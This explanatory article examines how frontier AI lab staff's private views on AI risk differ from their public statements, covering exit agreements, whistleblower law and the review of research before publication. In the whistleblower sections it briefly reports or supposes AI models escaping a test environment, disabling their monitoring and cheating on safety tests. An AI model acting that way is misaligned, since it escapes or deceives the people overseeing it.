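# The gap between what frontier AI lab staff privately believe about AI risk and what they say in public

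## What counts as a gap between private belief and public statement

The gap between private belief and public statement is the difference between what someone at a company building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) thinks about its dangers and what that person tells the public. Some staff say publicly what they believe, while others give a milder or stronger version, or say nothing.

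The gap matters because senators, investors and other outsiders tend to treat what lab staff say as evidence of how bad things could get, since staff work with models that nobody outside the companies has seen. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Coxon's post passed 100 million views in days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes the political response over roughly the next 48 hours: Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development.

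People who treat a researcher's warning as evidence of danger infer first that the researcher believes it and then that the belief is correct. Either inference can be wrong, and even a complete record of what every researcher privately believes would not show whether they are right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls it "reckless" to dismiss people who see unreleased models, but also acknowledges that nobody can validate warnings this vague. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Yet he also told CNN, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Nor does wide circulation show that a claim is true. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on the "availability cascade",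 in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it, and true claims spread this way as readily as false ones.

### Some vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that builds the most capable general AI models. California has a more exact legal definition, which covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and has a separate category for those earning over $500 million a year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

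Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, but some definitions set a much lower bar. California's SB 53, for example, uses the phrase for a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of roughly 50 or more people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. An employee who tells a California official that catastrophic risk is substantial and tells a podcast host that catastrophe is unlikely may therefore be consistent.

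P(doom) means a person's own probability that AI leads to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Some people count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", without limiting this to the death of all humans or to a particular period, so the difference between the two figures is not meaningful.

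*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment in its glossary as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned system uses its capabilities in ways that conflict with them. Much of the worry among lab staff is about misaligned systems that become too capable for people to stop.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full version of this process, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable. Some people fear that each new system would arrive before people had understood the last one.

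### The definition

A private view is what a person believes about AI risk, as far as anyone can infer from settings where speaking has few consequences for them. A public statement is what that person says where the public, press, investors or officials can attribute it to them.

The gap, for one person on one question at one date, is the probability that the person has good reason to expect listeners to take away from the public statement, minus the probability that the person privately holds. A negative gap is understatement and a positive gap is overstatement. A researcher who privately puts a risk at 20 percent, but has good reason to expect a reporter to take away 5 percent, has understated it by 15 points. A researcher who puts it at 2 percent, but has good reason to expect a conference audience to take away 10 percent, has overstated it by 8 points.

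The subtraction is meaningless unless all three conditions hold. For example, someone who said 5 percent in 2024 and says 20 percent in 2026 may have changed their mind. Because *s* is defined by what listeners will take away, not by the literal words, the definition also covers statements that are true but misleading.

A gap can take five forms. The simplest is silence, when a person has a view and an occasion to share it but says nothing. Silence has no direction because there is no *s*, and the unstated number could be 1 percent or 50 percent. In a resignation post quoted by TechSpot, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If that is right, some of the silent staff there are less worried than those who speak.

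Softening means publicly stating a weaker version of a private belief. Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of this, writing that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice fear in private. This is one departing employee's account of people Coxon did not name, but reporters have drawn a similar contrast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described builders stating their fears privately "and, in more careful ways, publicly". Similar complaints go back to at least 2017. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled objecting that year to a summary published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10 percent. Based on private correspondence with researchers, the commenter thought more than 80 percent of specialists would put the risk above 10 percent.

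Selective emphasis means choosing true statements to give the listener a false impression. Suppose a journalist asks a lab's spokesperson about the risk of human extinction from AI, and the spokesperson replies that the company has assessed its current models and found very little danger. That answer may be accurate, but it misleads the journalist if the spokesperson privately fears the models due in three years.

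Staff can also create a gap by exaggerating the risk in public, and critics of the labs think this is common. Axios reports their accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the incumbents. But a company can profit from a warning that the speaker sincerely believes, so a profit motive alone doesn't establish a gap. Coxon gave up equity on leaving, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That removes one motive for exaggerating but leaves others, such as wanting a policy to pass.

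In a flat contradiction, someone publicly denies what they privately believe. For example, a researcher might tell friends over dinner that there is a 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, then say on stage that no serious person believes AI could cause one. This form is the easiest to recognise but probably the hardest to document, because an outsider needs records of both the private and the public statement, on the same question and from around the same time.

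### Ten researchers

People often use "gap" to mean three different things: a difference between what a person says and what that person believes, a difference between the views of people who speak publicly and those who don't, and a difference between a company's official position and what its staff think. Only the first involves anyone misrepresenting a belief, but the other two can also be large.

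Suppose ten researchers privately put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, and everyone who speaks publicly gives their honest estimate.

| Who speaks | Mean the public hears | Median the public hears |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 12.6% | 5% |
| All but the three most worried | about 3.7% | 2% |
| Only the three most worried | about 33% | 30% |

The public figure changes by a factor of nine even though nobody has lied. If all ten people spoke dishonestly, each giving half their real estimate, the public would hear a mean of 6.3 percent. That is closer to the true mean of 12.6 percent than the 3.7 percent the public hears when seven people speak honestly and three stay quiet.

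A careful listener could at least work out limits. Seven colleagues' public answers add up to 26, and the three silent colleagues might each hold any estimate from 0 to 100 percent, so the true mean is between 2.6 and 32.6 percent. If only the three most worried speak, the limits are 10 and 80 percent. Narrowing those ranges requires some knowledge of why the others are silent.

This distortion, in which the people who answer differ from those who don't, is a selection effect, and it can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50 percent from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, against 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The populations, wording and dates also differed, so self-selection explains only part of the difference. Inside the labs, the bias could depend on seniority.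 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in reply to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, a public that hears mostly from senior staff will overestimate how worried the average employee is, even if those senior staff are all candid.

A company's public statement can match the typical view of its staff and still differ from what many of them believe. If the ten researchers all worked at one firm and its spokesperson announced a risk of 5 percent, that figure would match the staff median, yet four of the ten would think the risk was at least twice as high. Staff who disagree with the company's position often distinguish their own views from it. Julie Steele, who works on OpenAI's safety team, called for the industry to slow down and said this was a personal view, as The Next Web reported in *AI researchers back an extinction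 warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

A company's conduct can also differ from what its leaders say. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, arguing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. It also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against their public message. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Even if Bores is right about OpenAI's conduct, that doesn't show whether Pachocki believes what he said.

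### Hard cases

Some people have no settled view to misstate, and the probability they give depends on the day and on how the question is put to them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, hints at how common this may be. Researchers who were asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5 percent. Others were asked about that outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. These answers look more like gut feelings that shift with the wording than reports of a settled estimate.

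If someone's honest answers vary between 1 and 30 percent, *v* is a range, and telling a reporter "maybe 10" shows no gap. Saying "it is 10 percent" would overstate how sure they are, which is a separate fault. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that inside a lab a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody outside would accept those odds from a plane or a drug.

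Other people have firm views but give different numbers because they are answering different questions. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent less than a year later. The difference between these estimates doesn't measure a gap between private belief and public statement, because they differ in both scope and date. The report covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, while Hubinger's estimate covers whatever anyone builds over the next decade. Anthropic's own rating also changed in the meantime. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats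 with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

A researcher who says "serious risk" may mean 2 percent, while listeners may assume a different number. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that in 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took the phrase to mean about 65 percent, but when he asked the board members what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A later table in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* lists the phrase under "no consensus". The most common answer was 60 percent among analysts and 70 percent among policy respondents, and only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer.

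Two percent is well outside that range. Whether this counts as a gap depends on how the speaker expected listeners to interpret the phrase. A researcher who considers any 2 percent chance of extinction serious, and assumes listeners will hear it that way, has been unclear, but one who chooses the phrase because the audience will hear something like 60 percent has exaggerated without saying anything false. Vague wording can also hide understatement. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers could take "meaningful" to mean 3 percent or 40 percent.

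### Why a private view is always an inference

Nobody can observe *v* directly, only what a person says or does in some setting, and every setting carries risks for the speaker. Someone quoted by name in a newspaper can lose a job or a friend, or be sued. An anonymous survey, a message to a colleague or an interview after leaving is usually less risky, so it is reasonable to give more weight to what people say there when estimating what they believe.

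People still face some social pressure when they speak privately, and it may not push them to sound calm. At a lab where most of the team is frightened, an employee may find it awkward to say at lunch that the risk is 1 percent. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view one does not hold because of how others will react, and it can happen among friends as easily as on television. Anonymity protects employees who exaggerate their fears as well as those who admit them.

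If a researcher tells colleagues the risk is 20 percent and tells a reporter it is 5 percent, there are at least two possible explanations. The researcher may have lowered the number for the press or raised it for colleagues. We can test these explanations by looking at what the researcher says in settings with different pressures. If the researcher also gives 20 percent on an anonymous form and to a sceptical friend outside the industry, they more likely lowered the number for the reporter. If they tell the friend 5 percent, they more likely raised it for colleagues.

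## Contracts that limit what current and former staff may say

Some lab staff would have to break a contract to say publicly what they believe. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), bars a person from revealing a company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the company, even with information that is true and public. Journalists often use "NDA" for a document that contains both, which obscures the difference.

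Suppose a researcher leaves a lab and says on a podcast, "I think my old employer's plan for superintelligence will fail." A non-disparagement clause forbids this because it is criticism. A confidentiality agreement alone usually doesn't, because the researcher has given an opinion without revealing a secret. That changes if the plan is secret or the researcher explains the opinion by describing an unpublished test.

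| What the former employee says | Does a non-disparagement clause forbid it? | Does a confidentiality agreement forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I think my old employer's plan for superintelligence will fail." | Yes | Usually not |
| "The plan will fail, because the model cheated in an unpublished safety test." | Yes | Yes |
| "My old employer exaggerates the danger to impress investors." | Yes | Usually not |
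| "The next model comes out in March." (not yet announced) | No | Yes |
| "I put the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 percent." | Probably not | No |

What current and former staff may say depends on the wording of the contract. For example, a company with a broad non-disparagement clause might argue that a former employee who gives a 20 percent chance of extinction from AI has disparaged its product.

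A non-disparagement clause silences both people who think the company is reckless and people who think its warnings about AI risk are hype. The public therefore hears a more flattering account of the company than its former staff would freely give, but can't tell from the clause alone whether the silenced critics are more or less worried about AI risk than the company is.

These clauses are common outside AI too. Christine Shen, a lawyer, writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (2024) that they have been standard in separation agreements for years. OpenAI's version was unusual because of what a departing employee could lose by refusing it.

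### OpenAI's exit agreements

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by Vox on 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper described an exit agreement that barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

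Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, and it vests once an employee has worked there long enough to earn it. Equity often made up most of OpenAI employees' expected pay, and they tended to think of vested equity as money they already had. Piper estimated that a typical departing employee's stake was likely worth millions of dollars.

In a second article five days later, Vox published documents showing how the company pressured leavers to sign. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days. When one leaver asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another representative told a second leaver that not signing "could impact your equity". Leavers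 who agreed to stay silent received only the equity they had already earned.

Most former employees signed. One who declined and sought legal advice then received new documents with a different threat, that anyone who didn't sign would be shut out of future tender offers, occasions when the company arranges for people to sell their equity. Staff depended on these offers because OpenAI was a private company and they couldn't sell their equity on a stock exchange. The company could carry out this threat and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity, even though a stake that its owner can't sell is worth far less.

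Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, left without signing the non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. A departing employee who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of losing $2 million faces an expected cost of $100,000 for refusing to sign. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat could still have kept many people quiet.

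OpenAI gave that assurance after Piper's first article appeared, and added that it would not cancel equity in future. People close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and wrote that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

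The documents that Vox obtained seem to conflict with those accounts. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that allowed the company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". His signature shows that he approved the papers, though he may not have read every clause. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote in a court declaration that year that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

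On 22 May OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. In June a spokesperson told Engadget that OpenAI had released all former employees, without mentioning the exception (*AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*). Outsiders could not easily check either statement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from that period, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release.

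The secrecy probably misled the public more than the ban did. People who know that a former employee is barred from criticising a company can give less weight to that person's silence or praise. Before May 2024, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew to do this. When Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned that month, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Piper's reporting does not show that the exit agreement influenced this message, but readers could not rule it out. Not everyone who left stayed quiet. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, publicly criticised the company's safety culture within days of resigning.

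### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, whistleblowers took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They complained that OpenAI had made employees sign away federal rights, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the regulator, and a contract can break that rule even if it never stops anyone from doing so.

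Senator Chuck Grassley followed up with a letter to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023 and whether the company had granted it, and he requested copies of any revised agreements. The whistleblowers' complaint is an allegation about contact with regulators, so even if it had fully succeeded, it would not have established a right to criticise OpenAI in public.

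### Anthropic's exit terms

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that the company had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep them secret. A cofounder of Anthropic replied that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The cofounder said the company had concluded that this conflicted with its mission, had been removing the terms since 1 June, and had never tied them to vested equity.

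Habryka objected that this didn't answer the question about secrecy. The cofounder, Sam McCandlish, then wrote in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*: "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a ..." He said everyone who had signed one was now free to disclose it, but the company would continue to honour mutual agreements. A former employee reported in the same discussion that their agreement had explicitly barred them from mentioning its existence or terms, and that Anthropic had since released them.

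An Anthropic employee who turned down severance to keep the right to criticise the company would give up extra money, whereas OpenAI's leavers stood to lose pay they had already earned. The pressure at Anthropic was therefore probably weaker, and it would have reached fewer people, since many who resign are not offered severance. For those who did sign a secret agreement, the effect on what the public heard was much the same.

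### What California law protects

California's SB 53, the AI safety law signed in September 2025, now sets some limits on what a lab may put in a contract. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that the law's protection for people who report problems depends on their job. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a company's false public statements about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

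LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify for the protections, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. Contractors do not qualify, even though labs often hire them to test models. The protections apply only to employment contracts under California law, so they would not cover a Google DeepMind researcher with a British contract.

A covered employee is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a single incident must meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or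 evades its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a risk of significant harm to one person.

The employee must also tell the right people. The statute, as published by FindLaw, protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

- California's attorney general
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over the employee
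- another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem

Journalists and the public are not on the list. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent these disclosures. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, takes this to mean that companies cannot get around the law by having staff sign broad non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements. A clause like OpenAI's old one therefore could not stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. The whistleblower section would not stop a company from using the same clause against someone who criticised it in a newspaper, although other laws might.

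The law makes it easier for a covered employee to prove retaliation. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. This could matter a great deal, because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. OpenAI denied any connection, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

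LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

### The federal bill

Congress has considered broader protection but has not enacted it. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate in May 2025, with support from both parties. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists the bill's referral to committee that month as the latest action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the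 House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other bills, both on AI safety.

The whistleblower bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it has no 50-person threshold. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned an official might have struggled to show a risk as large as SB 53 requires, but the federal bill's standard would have been easier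 to meet.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) detail the bill's weaknesses in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They work with organisations that want Congress to pass a stronger version, but their criticisms rest on the bill's text. The part on dangers refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond", so a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response as a defence.

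The bill offers double back pay to people who suffer retaliation, but it does not state whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, it would leave roughly $245,000 to $317,000 of a year's pay out of the calculation. The bill also does nothing for employees on employer-sponsored visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country along with their job.

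The federal bill is weaker than SB 53 on contracts in one respect. It would stop a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has already made a protected report, but it would not ban contracts that discourage people from reporting. Gitau and colleagues argue that most of the silence comes from employees who believe, rightly or wrongly, that a contract binds them. They don't say how many such employees there are, though the OpenAI affair shows how easily staff could come to believe this.

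### What the companies disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic kept confidentiality terms after dropping their standard non-disparagement clauses. In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". In response, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee that included board members. Both may help managers learn what staff believe, but they don't inform the public.

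SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year, but its whistleblower section doesn't require them to publish their internal reporting policies or exit contracts. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises lab staff, presses companies for more openness through a campaign called Publish Your Policies. When a company announces that it has removed a clause from its standard paperwork, outsiders still learn nothing about agreements it negotiated individually, which may well involve its most senior staff.

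### Does the law protect a bare opinion?

Suppose a safety researcher at a Californian lab believes there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and wants to say so.

If the researcher posts the number on X, SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation, because the public is not one of the law's permitted recipients. The federal bill has no provision for going public either. The First Amendment restrains the government and does not generally stop a private employer from firing someone for what they say.

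The attorney general is an eligible recipient for the number, but the content of the disclosure must also qualify. The law protects information that the researcher reasonably believes reveals a specific danger from the developer's activities. "I put extinction at 20 percent" doesn't identify a model, an activity or how the disaster would happen, and it may be an estimate for the whole industry over several decades. A court would probably find it too vague, even if the researcher was sincere and the number was alarming.

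To use the anonymous internal channel, staff need only believe in good faith that the company's activities pose such a danger, so a researcher with little more than a strong hunch could perhaps submit a report. But LawAI points out that the protection against retaliation still requires reasonable cause. If the researcher's anonymity failed, they could have no claim under this section even if they had used the channel properly.

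Suppose the researcher writes to the attorney general that the lab's next model disabled its monitoring in three tests, that it could carry out a major cyberattack if it escaped control, and that managers plan to release it anyway. That report has a good chance of protection, and would have the same chance without the 20 percent estimate. The law protects the disclosure of evidence that may lie behind an opinion, so it does little for someone whose pessimism comes from published research and the general pace of progress. It also does little for a colleague who puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks the company is scaremongering, unless they can show that the company has broken the law.

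Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would protect some disclosures to the public when official channels had failed, when using them would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment, or when the employee reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious. A researcher who had watched managers ignore three safety tests could then go to a newspaper. A researcher who had only a numerical estimate of risk would still have to connect it to a danger that the law recognises.

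## Company approval of papers, interviews and posts

Even without a non-disparagement clause, current lab employees aren't free to publish whatever they think. Large technology companies commonly review research papers before publication, route journalists' questions through a press office and set rules for social media.

These controls can limit speech in three ways. Company rules can forbid staff from discussing a subject, such as an unreleased model. A review can change what a researcher wrote before it is published. A researcher can also drop an idea before anyone at the company has seen it, because they assume managers would refuse or that asking would hurt their career.

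Rules are usually written down, and reviews produce emails and earlier drafts, so a reporter or a court may eventually find evidence of either, but there is no such record of a paper that nobody wrote. Suppose a lab's researchers have ideas for 40 papers about dangerous behaviour in AI models. They never write 15 of them because they expect trouble. They submit the other 25, and the company rejects one. The company can truthfully say that it approves 96 percent of the safety papers it reviews, although the public will never see 16 of the 40. A low rejection rate may even result from a review so strict that staff no longer submit anything they expect it to reject. Staff can also misjudge what the company would accept, and managers may then be sincerely puzzled that anyone feels silenced.

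### Research papers

In 2020 Google added a check for "sensitive topics" to its usual review of papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Eight current and former employees described the extra step to Reuters. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carried the Reuters story, lists bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Covid-19, religion and self-driving vehicles among the topics. Techzine's *Google scientists told to portray AI only in a positive light* reports that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing some subjects, including face analysis. The Reuters reporters, Dave and Dastin, quote an internal page for research staff that gave the reason: "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

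That summer, a senior manager reviewed a study of content-recommendation technology shortly before publication and told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. Techzine reports that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Google declined to comment to Reuters.

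Authors could follow both of the manager's instructions by describing every problem in language that worries the reader less. Someone who read only the finished study couldn't detect this softening. The requirement to consult public relations staff before starting may have had a larger effect than the edits, because a researcher who dislikes the prospect can pick an easier subject. The topics Reuters listed don't include human extinction or loss of control, so although Google had the means to soften papers on catastrophic risk, the case doesn't show whether it ever did.

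Five years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its own publication rules. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people told the newspaper that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", the Google research behind today's language models.

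The scientists complained that the company was guarding its commercial lead, not that it was hiding catastrophic risk, but the rules could still distort what the public believes about AI. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work showing weak performance by Google's models, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Hiding a test that Google's model fails may lead outsiders to think AI is more capable than it is, and so perhaps more dangerous, while hiding a security flaw in a rival's model may lead them to think AI is safer than it is. Delay matters too, because a warning published six months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

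OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2025 about its economic research. Four sources told Wired that the company had become hesitant to publish findings about AI's negative effects, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two members of the economic research team left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). He went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for threats to public safety (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope (CleanTechnica, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue*, 2025).

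OpenAI's reply doesn't refute the complaint, because a company can expand a team's scope while becoming more cautious about what it publishes. The sources describe hesitancy, which is much harder to document than a ban. Cunningham's message, which exists only because Cunningham left, is the clearest record of the disagreement.

OpenAI may not treat papers on catastrophic risk the same way. A finding about job losses concerns products the company sells today, and may embarrass it more than a warning about future superintelligence. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, has said the company publishes safety research "worthy of genuine praise".

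### Interviews and posts

A press office can change what the public hears by choosing who speaks, even if it doesn't alter anyone's words. If it approved interviews only for the six least worried of the ten researchers described earlier, the public would hear an average of about 2.7 percent instead of 12.6 percent. A company that wanted to seem gravely concerned could instead put forward its most worried staff.

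Social media posts are harder to control in advance. An employee can publish one in seconds, so managers often learn of it when everyone else does. Managers can then punish the employee or demand that they delete the post.

Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at Elon Musk's company xAI, said in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post or be fired. He resigned instead. The post was his personal ranking of AI models for writing code, which placed the unreleased Grok 3 below several OpenAI models and marked it "tbd". According to Futurism, De Kraker told his followers that xAI's stated reason was that even writing "Grok 3 – TBD" revealed confidential information. Musk had announced the model on the same platform more than a month earlier. De Kraker thought xAI was probably also annoyed that he hadn't ranked the model higher. Musk replied to the resignation post with "That's weird",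 according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced* (2025).

De Kraker's post shows that a confidentiality rule can cover an opinion that discloses very little, although the post had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A researcher who wants to explain why the next model frightens them has to mention that model, and under xAI's reported position they could have been fired for that alone.

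Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, another former xAI engineer, is suing the company in a California state court. Kim claims that he repeatedly told supervisors xAI was failing to prioritise safety while developing Grok, and that it fired him for this in September 2025, before a planned presentation on safety to its leaders. His allegations don't involve public speech, but employees who expect punishment for complaining to a supervisor are unlikely to think that complaining publicly would be safer.

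The dismissals most closely related to catastrophic risk were at OpenAI, which said on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) links the case to work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, and notes that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. According to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes.

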